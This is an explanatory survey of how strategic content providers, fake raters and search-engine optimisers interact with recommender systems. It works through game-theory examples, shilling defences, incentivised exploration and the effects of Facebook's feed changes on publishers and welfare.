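# Recommender systems and social welfare: how strategic providers and users have been studied since collaborative filtering

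## How recommenders moved from predicting ratings to shaping what gets made

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user of a website or app, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed or the songs in a Spotify playlist. Early systems in the 1990s sorted messages and films that already existed, and their designers judged them by how well they predicted what each person would like. A provider is anyone who supplies items, such as a video maker, musician, newspaper or advertiser. Much of what recommenders sort today comes from providers who can see what the system favours and adjust what they make. Providers compete for exposure, meaning the number or share of users to whom the system shows their items.

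Economists call behaviour strategic when someone chooses an action based on how they expect others, or in this case an algorithm, to respond. Mostly in the past ten years, researchers have studied how strategic behaviour by providers and users affects the welfare of both, and what the platform (the company that runs the recommender) can do about it.

### Predicting ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the ratings or behaviour of other users. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described one of the first automated versions. They built it for Usenet, a bulletin board that computers around the world shared. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and servers used the scores to predict how much other readers would like the same articles. The task amounts to filling in the blanks of a table. Take three invented readers and four articles:

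| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Article 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Article 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Article 4 | ? | 5 | 2 |

Ana has not read article 4, but Ana's score for it can be predicted from the three readers' scores without using the article's content. On the first three articles, Ben's scores rise and fall with Ana's (a correlation of +1), while Cleo's move in the opposite direction (a correlation of −1). All three readers average 3 on those articles. Ben gave article 4 a 5, two points above Ben's average, which raises the prediction for Ana. Cleo gave it a 2, one point below Cleo's average, which also raises the prediction because Cleo tends to dislike what Ana likes. The weighted average of the two is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so the prediction for Ana is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

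Real rating tables are mostly blank, and two users may have rated almost none of the same items. Matrix factorisation handles these gaps better. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explained the method to a general technical audience. It gives each user and item an embedding, a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers that places users and items in the same space. For films, one number might reflect how serious the film is and another how much action it has, though nobody specifies these meanings in advance. The inner product of two embeddings (multiply them number by number, then add the results) measures how well the user and item match.

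The full prediction also accounts for how well liked a film is and how hard a person is to please. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating across all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user called Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the starting estimate is 3.9. Suppose Joe's embedding is (1, −0.5) and the film's is (0.6, 0.4). Their inner product is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which raises the prediction to 4.3. To find the embeddings, the software compares each known rating with its current prediction and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the squared error. A penalty on large values keeps the model from fitting noise.

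The Netflix Prize made this method famous. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to some 17,000 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team to beat its own software by 10 percent on a hidden set of ratings. Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap in stars between predicted and actual ratings. Its own software scored 0.9514, so the target was 0.8563. A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky won in 2009.

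### Catalogues that users supply

In 2006, better predictions could not change the films Netflix already stocked. Sharing services that grew up around the same time let users add to the catalogue. Flickr opened to photographers in 2004 and YouTube to anyone with a video in 2005. Instagram followed in 2010. TikTok, which ByteDance launched outside China in 2017, centred its app on algorithmic recommendations and made the accounts a user follows secondary.

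Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, put uploads to TikTok at about 34 million videos a day. At that rate, TikTok receives more items in a minute than the whole Netflix Prize catalogue contained. More than five billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average, and advertisers spent more than 200 billion dollars there in 2025. Providers want exposure partly because it helps them earn money from sources other than the platforms. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that American social media providers will get 59 percent of their revenue from sponsorships in 2026, and about 24 percent from platform payments.

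The people who fill these catalogues also study them. A YouTube provider cannot see the embedding the system assigns to a video. But Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that popular providers have detailed statistics on who watched, where viewers came from and what kept them watching, and can copy whatever works for others. Through trial and error, providers can achieve much of what they could if they knew the algorithm directly.

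### The fixed-catalogue assumption

A recommender that only predicts relevance assumes that its algorithm changes neither the items on offer nor how users respond to any given item. If that is true, the best the platform can do for its users is show each of them the item with the highest predicted score. This rule is called the myopic policy because it ignores later effects on supply. Search engines have a similar rule, the probability ranking principle.

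Koren and colleagues let a film's popularity and users' tastes drift over time in their model, but they held each film's characteristics constant because "items are static in nature". That is plainly right for films on DVD. They attributed the drift to outside causes, such as fashion or a change of mood, and not to the system's recommendations. The Netflix contest also left out any effect of recommendations, because it was decided by hidden ratings that customers had already given.

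Resnick and colleagues expected GroupLens, an early recommender, to change what people posted. Few users would read low-quality articles, so "the incentive to post them will decrease". They also saw that ratings collected under one algorithm are a biased sample for testing another, because readers choose articles by the scores they are shown and might have read and liked different articles under the other algorithm. For their next trial, they therefore asked participants to rate every article in a common set. Fake ratings soon became a problem as well.

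Platforms now usually test a change to their algorithm with an A/B test, in which a random subset of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. This measures how users respond to the existing catalogue, but Hron and colleagues argue that it misses how providers respond. A platform cannot easily split providers into separate groups, because users in both groups see the same videos, and providers often take longer to adapt than the test runs. A change that passes every test can therefore still make the catalogue worse a year later.

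### What publishers, parties and musicians did

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally produced material. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. The company gave a post one point for a like, five for an emotional reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and thirty for a significant comment. A post that started a quarrel could collect far more points than one that people simply liked.

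That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. His example was a post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from politicians. In an April 2019 report, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative before the change to 80 percent negative after it, and that the team blamed the algorithm.

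That figure is widely quoted, but it is weaker than it looks. A Washington Post report, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the parties' complaints with an independent analysis of their posts. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party grew more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. The evidence is good that the incentive changed, but mixed on whether the big parties followed it.

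A change to the algorithm can also alter feeds even if providers keep publishing the same posts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares three changes to the feed and reports that the 2018 one had the largest effect on the share of political posts that users saw, and that this effect was immediate and lasting. Such a fast shift probably came more from the algorithm's selection than from changes in what providers published. Isolating the providers' part requires knowing what they would have published if the algorithm had stayed the same.

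Newspapers offer a way to test whether recommenders change what gets written, because their print editions do not pass through Facebook's feed. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared print and online headlines for the same articles in eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. The online headlines were more partisan and more negative in tone. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content. The slant of online headlines promptly moved closer to that of the print versions, but the difference in tone did not change. Shen then built a statistical model of readers, the algorithm and newspapers, and estimated that about 90 percent of the extra online slant would disappear if the algorithm stopped giving slant added weight. This estimate depends on the model, including its assumption that papers add slant online only to win recommendations.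 The 2022 shift in headlines is evidence that does not rely on the model, though it is a single event.

Providers can also respond by improving what they publish, much as Resnick and colleagues had hoped in 1994. Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour quality news and limit uninformative posts. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) again used print editions as the comparison. They found that German newspapers then posted about 30 percent more substantive political news on Facebook, and that each paper's coverage became less concentrated on a few political viewpoints.

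Music is the most commonly cited example, but cause and effect are harder to separate here. Morris (2019), in *Songs Are Getting Shorter. Blame the Economics of Streaming Music*, reported that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, lasted three and a half minutes in early 2019, 20 seconds less than five years before. The payment rules give musicians a reason to make shorter songs. Spotify pays for a stream only after 30 seconds of listening. The economist Luis Aguiar told the University of Zurich's news service that this puts songs with long introductions at a disadvantage. Spotify also pays per stream, not per minute. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) gives the example of a fan with twelve minutes to spare, who can play three four-minute songs or four three-minute songs, and the second choice may earn the artist more.

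Using Spotify data, the University of Virginia dissertation *Music Ex Machina* attributes a 40-second fall in the length of Hot 100 songs since 2010 to streaming services and their recommenders. But the vocals and the title had been coming earlier in hit songs since the 1980s, well before streaming, and the evidence that Spotify sped up that trend is weak. It is also hard to separate the effect of the recommender from that of the payment rule, because both arrived with the same services.

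### A game with two providers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, has terms for describing these cases. A strategy is what a player chooses to do, and a payoff is what the player gets after everyone has chosen. Suppose a video service has 100 users, of whom 70 want football and 30 want chess, and two providers, A and B, who can each make one video. The recommender predicts tastes perfectly. It shows each user a video on the subject they want, and if both videos are on that subject, it splits those users evenly between them. Users leave if neither video is on their subject. Each provider's payoff is its exposure, meaning the number of users who are shown its video.

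| What the providers make | A's viewers | B's viewers | Users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both football | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| A football, B chess | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| A chess, B football | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Both chess | 15 | 15 | 30 |

If B makes football, A gets 35 viewers with football and 30 with chess. If B makes chess, A gets 70 with football and 15 with chess. Football is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both make football. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching alone.

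In this equilibrium 70 users get what they want, but all 100 would have if the providers had divided the subjects between them. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 100/70, or about 1.43. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest caused no loss of welfare. The recommender matched every user to the best video available, so the loss came from which videos the providers chose to make.

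The outcome depends on how many users prefer each subject. With 60 football fans and 40 chess fans, a provider whose rival makes football does better with chess (40 viewers against 30), so the two providers choose different subjects and every user gets what they want. This is a pure equilibrium, in which each provider makes a definite choice. The same game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each provider chooses at random and makes football with probability 0.8. The providers then often choose the same subject, and on average only 72 users get what they want. The price of anarchy is 1 if only pure equilibria are counted and about 1.39 if mixed ones are included.

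The example so far assumes that users leave when they find nothing they like, but on an endless feed many keep scrolling. If the 60 football fans and 40 chess fans will watch the other subject when nothing better is available, but get no value from it, two football videos draw 50 viewers each. A provider who switched to chess would drop to 40. Both providers therefore stay with football, this time in the only equilibrium, and 40 people watch something they do not care for. The economist Harold Hotelling described the same tendency to converge in 1929, using two shops on a street that both end up in the middle. Hron and colleagues prove that the simplest two-provider version of their own model, in which providers divide a fixed pool of attention, is equivalent to Hotelling's game.

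Some models treat exposure alone as a provider's payoff, but *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) subtracts the cost of production from the number of users a provider wins. This cost matters once providers can choose an item's quality as well as its subject.

### Whose welfare

The price of anarchy depends on whose welfare it measures. User welfare is the total value that users get from what the system shows them, which is 60 in the scrolling example, at one unit per satisfied user. Engagement is what the platform can measure of their response, such as clicks, likes and watch time, and in the example it is 100 views. Provider welfare is the providers' total payoff, which is 100 minus the cost of making the videos. The platform's revenue comes mostly from advertising, so it follows the views. If the providers had split the subjects, user welfare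 would have risen to 100, and provider welfare would have stayed the same unless production costs changed. Engagement and revenue would also have stayed the same, so a platform that tracked only engagement could not have detected the difference.

Chen and colleagues model the payoffs of viewers, providers and the platform separately. A viewer's payoff rises with the quality of an item in a category they like and falls with each unit of attention they give to a video or an advertisement. A provider's payoff rises with attention and falls with effort. The platform earns a fixed amount for each unit of attention that viewers give to advertisements. If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued quality, the most profitable content for it to support would also create the most value for viewers, though the platform would take all of that value back by making them watch advertisements.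 In practice viewers' valuations are private, so the platform gives weight only to the part of their benefit that it can turn into advertising revenue, and its choice of content can differ from what would suit viewers best.

Facebook's 2018 change affected these quantities differently, and the differences were publicly visible. Time on the service fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the long decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly held up better, so even the measures of engagement did not all move the same way. When the company surveyed users that summer, many said that their feeds had got worse. Publishers' results varied widely. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent against the previous six months, and that of the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46 percent. The European parties that told Facebook they feared for democracy were worried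 about an effect on whole electorates, which none of the four measures includes.

In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped giving extra reach to civic and health posts that it expected long chains of users to reshare and comment on. Tests had shown that removing this boost reduced the spread of false content. Facebook's integrity team, which works on content quality, proposed applying the change more widely. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the wider change if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of engagement.

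## Raters who lie, stay silent or wait for others to try first

A recommender based on ratings needs people to rate items and to do so honestly. Neither was assured in GroupLens, because scoring an article took effort and mostly helped strangers, and anyone with something to promote could open an account and score it.

### Fake accounts

Some companies were already faking praise when collaborative filtering reached online shops. In June 2001 Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted films with quotes from invented critics, and some eBay users bought good feedback from other members. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) studied how similar deception could affect a recommender. Shilling is the use of false ratings, from fake accounts or hired people, to move an item up or down in other users' recommendations. A shill usually works for a provider, whereas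 fans and activists run their own campaigns and some users alter their clicks to improve their own feeds.

The invented GroupLens readers show why shilling works. Ana's predicted score for article 4 was 4.5, based on Ben's and Cleo's ratings. Suppose a rival of the article's author opens an account, copies Ana's scores for the first three articles and gives article 4 a 1. The new account correlates perfectly with Ana, so the software treats it as a reader with the same taste. The weighted average changes from (2 + 1)/2 to (2 + 1 − 2)/3, and Ana's prediction falls from 4.5 to 3.3. Three such accounts would lower it to 2.4. A real attacker seldom knows a particular person's scores, but accounts with typical ratings will resemble many users a little.

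Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that ran MovieLens, a film recommender. They took about a million of its ratings, from 7,463 users, added between 25 and 100 fake accounts, and tried to move 22 films up or down in the recommendations. They attacked two kinds of collaborative filtering, including the user-based kind, which looks for people who gave similar ratings, as GroupLens did. The strongest attack on the user-based kind raised the number of target films in the average user's top 40 from about 0.6 to about 11.5.

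The item-based kind finds films that the same people rated alike, then predicts from the user's own scores for those films. Fake accounts can change which films count as alike, but not the user's own scores. In the item-based system, the average user's top 40 still held fewer than one target film after the strongest attempt to promote them. Attempts to bury films could work against both kinds, but some cruder ones made the films more visible in the item-based system. Lam and Riedl were not sure why.

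None of the attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed them. The simulated accounts would have been easy to catch by other means, because each had rated every film, but real attackers would presumably be more careful. In the user-based system, the films with the fewest ratings were the easiest to push into people's top 40. New items have few ratings, and their providers also have the most to gain from promoting them. A long-time MovieLens user was convinced that shills were rating new films there. Lam and Riedl looked hard for evidence of this and found none, so they established only that the system was vulnerable.

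### Earning influence

Many early defences tried to recognise fake accounts by their rating patterns, which gives attackers a reason to change the pattern. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed letting in every account but making each one earn its influence. Resnick had earlier been the GroupLens paper's lead author.

Their method works separately for each user who receives recommendations, such as Ana. Each time another account rates an item, the software records the predicted rating for Ana just before and just after. If Ana later rates the item too, the other account gains credit if it moved the prediction closer to her rating and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away. The software limits how far an account can move a prediction, so that the account can never lose more credit than it has. A new account starts with c/n credit, where n is the number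 of fake accounts the platform is designed to withstand and c is the total damage they are allowed to do.

Suppose the platform predicts the chance that Ana will like an item, and measures error as the squared gap between that prediction and the outcome (1 if Ana likes it, 0 if not). It wants to limit the total damage from 100 fake accounts to 1, so it gives each new account a credit of 0.01. A bad item with a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Without a limit, a shill could raise both the prediction and the error to 1. With a credit of 0.01, the shill can raise the prediction only to about 0.51, where the error is 0.26 and the credit is used up. An honest newcomer faces the same limit on a good item. Moving that prediction to 0.51 cuts the error to 0.24 and roughly doubles the newcomer's credit. If every item starts at 0.5 and the newcomer is always right, the newcomer has full influence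 after eight items.

An attacker can build up credit with honest ratings and then use it to lie. But the harm from the lies is at most the good done by the honest ratings plus the starting allowance, so the net damage from n accounts never exceeds the limit c. Raters who want the most influence do best by making predictions accurate. The method needs no payments, and it works whatever share of the raters is honest.

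This disadvantages honest newcomers, whose first ratings the system mostly ignores. The information it discards from each of them grows slowly, at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. In the example, guarding against 1,000 fake accounts instead of 100 means that a newcomer needs eleven correct ratings instead of eight. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), report a proof that every method faces this trade-off. It takes many ratings to distinguish a well-informed rater from someone who guesses at random. Any system that is safe from guessers must therefore also ignore some well-informed raters, and one that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everyone.

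The guarantee therefore depends on accounts being hard to create in bulk. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) cites a finding that Expedia, which lets people review a hotel only after a verified stay, had fewer false reviews than TripAdvisor, which had no such rule. The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, but a false rating can distort later predictions too, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for that. Limiting prediction error also doesn't necessarily limit the loss of user welfare. The MovieLens attacks barely changed the average error, but they filled people's top 40 with films that someone wanted to sell.

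Later researchers have sought more guarantees of this kind. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a protocol for people deciding whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for groups of honest users with conflicting tastes. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a cycle in which designers build defences against existing attacks and attackers then devise new ones. Like Resnick and Sami, they respond with a recommender whose robustness guarantee can be proved in advance.

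### Paying people to go first

Even if all raters are honest, there may be too few of them. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) treats an evaluation as a public good, something one person can use without leaving less for others. Whoever tries a product first risks ending up with a bad one, while most of the benefit of the warning goes to other people, so everyone has a reason to wait.

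In their simplest case, two people consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gains 10 from a good product and loses 12 from a bad one, and one trial shows both of them which it is. The table gives their expected payoffs, with A's first.

| | B tries now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries now** | −1, −1 | −1, 5 |
| **A waits** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Trying the product now is worth (10 − 12)/2 = −1 on average. Waiting is worth 5 if the other person tries it, because the one who waits buys only if the product is good, and 0 if the other person also waits. Both therefore wait, and nobody learns anything. Total welfare is 0, when a single trial would have made it −1 + 5 = 4, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

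Any payment between 1 and 5 from the one who waits to the one who tries would leave neither worse off. Such bargains get harder to reach as the number of people grows, so Avery and colleagues propose a computerised broker that subsidises early evaluators. In this case, a subsidy of 6 would give each person an expected payoff of 5.

The broker may also need to change who goes first, since the keenest customer is not always the best choice. Suppose A's payoffs stay the same, but B gains 40 from a good product and loses 20 from a bad one. B is willing to try it, with an expected gain of 10, so A waits and gets 5, for a total of 15. If A went first, A would lose 1 but B would get 20, for a total of 19. Avery and colleagues compare A to a king's taster. A subsidy of 7 for going first produces the better order, since A then prefers trying (6) to waiting (5), while B still prefers waiting (20) to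 trying (17).

Ideally, the broker would charge or pay everyone the same for doing the same thing, cover its subsidies from its charges, and leave nobody worse off for taking part. Avery and colleagues prove that an efficient scheme can always have two of these properties but not, in general, all three. To cover the subsidies, the broker may have to charge later users the full amount that the early evaluations are worth to them, which differs from person to person.

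Their model also assumes honest reports. The broker pays evaluators the same whatever they say, so they have no reason to lie, but also no reason to take care. Rewarding people for agreeing with others would encourage effort, but also collusion and a reluctance to state unusual opinions. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) instead use each person's rating to forecast what another rater will say, and pay that person according to the forecast's accuracy. A diner who disliked a popular restaurant should still expect others to like it, though a little less confidently than before the meal. Honest rating is then a Nash equilibrium, so it is each rater's best choice if the others are honest. A shill may still do better by lying if a provider pays more for a false rating.

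Platforms rarely pay for ratings. Che and Hörner mention two small exceptions: Amazon's Vine programme, which gives selected reviewers free products, and the restaurant site LaFourchette, which gave discounts to diners who wrote reviews. They doubt that payment would work for films or songs, because a platform cannot easily check whether someone watched or listened carefully, and because the money may attract unrepresentative reviewers.

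A shortage of evaluations does more lasting harm to good products than to bad ones. After an unlucky early review, people may stop trying a good product, and then no new evaluations correct the mistake. A lucky early review of a bad product gets corrected because it leads more people to buy the product and discover that it is bad. The myopic policy can make the same error automatically, because it stops showing an item once the predicted score is too low. New providers then lose exposure, and users don't discover items they would have liked.

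### Mixing trials with informed advice

A platform that does not pay people to explore can influence them only by using what it knows and they don't. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, worked out how much exploration it can induce this way. In their model, users arrive one at a time, choose one of two options and leave. Each option has a fixed value that nobody knows at first. The platform sees every result, and users know only what it tells them.

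In one of their examples, the familiar option is worth anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and the new one is worth anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. The first user picks the familiar option. If the platform publishes the result, the second user will try the new option only if that result was negative, which has a probability of one in six. Otherwise every later user also picks the familiar option, even if the new one is worth 5.

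Now suppose the platform keeps the result to itself and recommends the new option to the second user whenever the familiar one was worth 1 or less. The user knows this rule but not the result. A user who gets the recommendation can infer that the familiar option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. That is no better than the new one, so the user has no reason to refuse, and the chance of a trial doubles to one in three. The platform can then persuade later users to explore even when the familiar option is worth more than 1, because they know that someone may have already tried the new one and found it better.

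Kremer and colleagues prove that under the best such policy, the total loss compared with a platform that could give users orders stays below a fixed limit, however many users arrive, so the average loss per user shrinks in proportion to one over the number of users. The method fails if even the familiar option's worst possible value beats the new option's average, because then no message will persuade anyone to explore.

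The navigation app Waze faces this problem because it learns how fast a road is from the people driving on it. Kremer and colleagues cite its president as saying that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. They add that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way, or people will stop using it.

A simpler example shows how often a platform can do this. A safe item is worth 0.5 to every user. A new item is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Half the time, the platform already knows whether the new item is good. It recommends the new item whenever it knows the item is good, and with probability a when it doesn't know the item's value.

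| What the platform knows | Probability | Chance that it recommends the new item | Effect on a user who obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is good | 0.1 | 1 | gains 0.5 |
| The item is bad | 0.4 | 0 | none |
| Nothing | 0.5 | a | loses 0.3 on average |

Informed recommendations add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the user's expected payoff, and trials subtract 0.5 × 0.3 × a = 0.15a. Users follow the recommendations if 0.05 ≥ 0.15a, so a can be at most 1/3. At that rate, five out of eight recommendations of the new item are trials. Users who follow these recommendations get 0.5 on average, the same as the safe item gives, so exploration uses up the whole benefit of the platform's information.

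A user who makes a trial loses 0.3 on average, but the trial has a one-in-five chance of revealing an item worth 0.5 more than the safe one to each later user, an expected gain of 0.1 per user. The expected total gain therefore exceeds the loss once more than three users follow. If the platform labelled its trials, nobody would make them, because users would know to expect 0.2 from a trial and 0.5 from the safe item.

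Che and Hörner study how the rate of trials should change after an item's release. They call a recommendation without evidence behind it "spam". Their platform can receive good news about an item but never bad news, so silence is evidence against the item. Even in a single period, with the numbers above, a platform that has heard nothing must lower its estimate from 0.2 to 1/9, and the highest rate of spam that users will accept falls from 1/3 to 1/7.

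Just after release, the platform can send almost no spam, because good news has had no time to arrive and users have reason to suspect any recommendation. As time passes, its recommendations become more believable because it is more likely to have received good news. With the same values, the formula in Che and Hörner allows the platform to spam 9 percent of users by the time silence has lowered its estimate to 0.15, and 16 percent at 0.10. At some point the platform becomes so pessimistic that further trials are not worthwhile, and it stops spamming. When users would not try the item on their own, this policy leads to slower learning than if the platform could order people to explore, but more exploration than full openness would.

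None of this can start unless the platform has a source of knowledge other than the users it is trying to persuade. It can learn from fans who would try the item anyway, or from its own research. The music service Pandora, for example, hired musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. Private recommendations also work better than public ones, because if everyone can see that the platform has recommended an item to only some users, they will realise that it is running a trial.

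### What the platform keeps back

Trial recommendations depend on withholding information, and Che and Hörner accept that users would never knowingly follow one. However, users in these models know the platform's rule, including how often it runs trials. They cannot tell whether a particular recommendation is a trial, but they know the odds that it is, and on average they do at least as well as they would on their own.

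Some individuals can lose a lot even when the average is good. In the example, four in five of the people who make a trial get nothing when they could have had 0.5. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, introduces the research as a way to build systems that benefit users as a group while placing a greater burden on some of them. That burden is easier to accept on a service that people use often. A daily Waze driver sometimes takes a bad route for the sake of others and benefits when others do the same, whereas someone choosing a surgeon may do so only once.

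A more serious problem is that real users cannot check the rule. If the platform in the example quietly raised a from 1/3 to 1, people who still trusted it would get an average of 0.33 from the new item instead of 0.5, and might take a long time to notice. Both models assume that the platform wants to maximise user welfare and sticks to its announced policy. Kremer and colleagues defend this assumption for TripAdvisor by arguing that advertising revenue depends on the number of visitors, which is highest when the average visitor is best served. But visits and views can stay high while people get less of what they value. Che and Hörner concede that a platform with advertising income may recommend too much, though they expect it to hold back for fear of losing users. They also describe how LinkedIn failed to hold back and paid 13 million dollars to settle a lawsuit over the repeated messages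 it sent to people in its users' address books, urging them to connect.

More recent work relaxes what these models assume about users. Immorlica and colleagues (2019) allow tastes to differ and find that a platform may never be able to persuade some types of user to try some items. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) calls the early models' assumptions about information restrictive. It guarantees that following the advice is an approximate equilibrium, so a user who expects others to follow it can gain only slightly by doing something else.

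Users may also learn things without the platform's knowledge, as when drivers listen to traffic reports or diners talk to friends. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which half of all users privately learn everything that happened to earlier users. The familiar option is worth between 0 and 1, and the new one is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first user takes the familiar option. If it proves to be worth more than 0.4, informed users will refuse to try the new one, and the platform cannot tell who they are. If the platform gives only advice that every recipient would follow, it can then never recommend the new option, and users keep losing value whenever that option is the better one. If the platform could identify the informed users, it could test the new option on the others.

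Chakarov and colleagues suggest that the platform choose what to reveal so that it learns enough from any reasonable choice a user might make, instead of trying to get users to obey. They count a choice as reasonable unless some alternative is at least as good in every case the user considers possible and better in at least one. This approach solves the example with informed users, but they also construct a case in which no message produces enough exploration.

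## Authors who rewrite pages to win search rankings

A shill changes what a recommender predicts about an item, but a provider can also change the item itself. In web search, the providers are authors who edit their pages to reach the top of the results. This practice, called search engine optimisation, ranges from writing more clearly to stuffing a page with popular search terms.

### The probability ranking principle

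Most search engines build on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. The engine estimates how likely each page is to be relevant to the query and lists the pages from most to least likely. If three pages have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, a user who reads the top two will find 1.4 relevant pages on average, and no other order would do better.

The probability ranking principle is optimal only if everyone who types the query values pages in the same way and the relevance of one page doesn't depend on the others. The second condition fails when the top two results repeat each other. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015), in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings*, pointed to a further condition, that authors don't change their pages in response to the ranking. They proved that when the first two conditions hold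 but this one doesn't, another rule can serve users better. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017), their extended version, works out when this happens.

### When authors choose their topics

In the simplest game, two authors each write one page on the same topic, and users read only the top result. An author's payoff is the value that users get from the page, so user welfare and provider welfare are equal. This assumption leaves out clickbait and other ways an author can profit from dissatisfied users.

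When 70 searches are for football and 30 are for chess, the game is the same as the earlier two-provider game. Both authors write about football, and users get 70 out of a possible 100. No other ranking rule would help, because half the football searches (35) are worth more to an author than all the chess searches (30). Ben Basat and colleagues prove that the principle keeps the price of anarchy at 1.5 or below in this kind of game, and that no rule can guarantee a lower value.

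The result changes if an author can cover both topics on one page. Suppose users get 1 from a page entirely on their topic and 0.8 from a mixed page, because they have to find the part they want. Ben Basat and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes puts the mixed page first on a football search, even though the football page is the better match. The table compares the principle with a version of this rule that puts the mixed page first 30 percent of the time.

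| Pages on offer | Payoffs under the principle | Total | Payoffs with randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, football | 35, 35 | 70 | 35, 35 | 70 |
| Football, mixed | 70, 24 | 94 | 49, 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Mixed, mixed | 40, 40 | 80 | 40, 40 | 80 |
| Football, chess | 70, 30 | 100 | 70, 30 | 100 |

Under the principle, an author whose rival writes about football gets 35 from football, 24 from a mixed page and 30 from chess, so both write about football. With randomness, the mixed page gets 40.8 and becomes the best reply. The rival still does best with football, and the total rises from 70 to 89.8. The game also has an equilibrium in which both authors choose at random between football and mixed pages, which still gives users about 81.

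Football searchers are worse off under the random rule. Once one football page and one mixed page exist, the rule shows 21 of the 70 football searchers a page worth 0.8 instead of 1, a total loss of 4.2. In an A/B test on those pages, users would therefore get a total of 94 under the principle and only 89.8 under the random rule. But if the search engine then dropped the randomness, the mixed page would earn only 24, so its author would go back to football and the users' total would fall to 70.

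This works only if mixed pages are useful enough. If users get a third or less of the full value from them, no ranking rule can guarantee a price of anarchy below 1.5. Randomness does not always favour variety. In some embedding models, covered in a later section, it draws providers towards the average taste.

Authors can also differ in skill. Suppose football and chess are equally popular. Author A can write a football page worth 1 or a chess page worth 0.9, while author B can write only a football page worth 0.9. Under the principle, A chooses football, B wins nothing and nobody covers chess, so users get a total value of 1 instead of a possible 1.8. If the search engine tossed a coin between football pages of similar quality, A would expect only 0.5 from football and would move to chess, leaving football to B. Ben Basat and colleagues show that the price of anarchy in such games can come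 arbitrarily close to 2 under the principle. With two authors, tossing a coin whenever the weaker page is at least about 68 percent as good as the better one lowers this limit to 1.683.

The coin can also keep authors on their weaker topics. Suppose A's pages are worth 1 on football and 0.7 on chess, and B's are the reverse. If each starts on their weaker topic, neither will move, because an author who joins the other's topic wins only half of its searches on average. Users get a total of 1.4 instead of 2. Under the principle, A could switch to football and win every search, and B would then move to chess.

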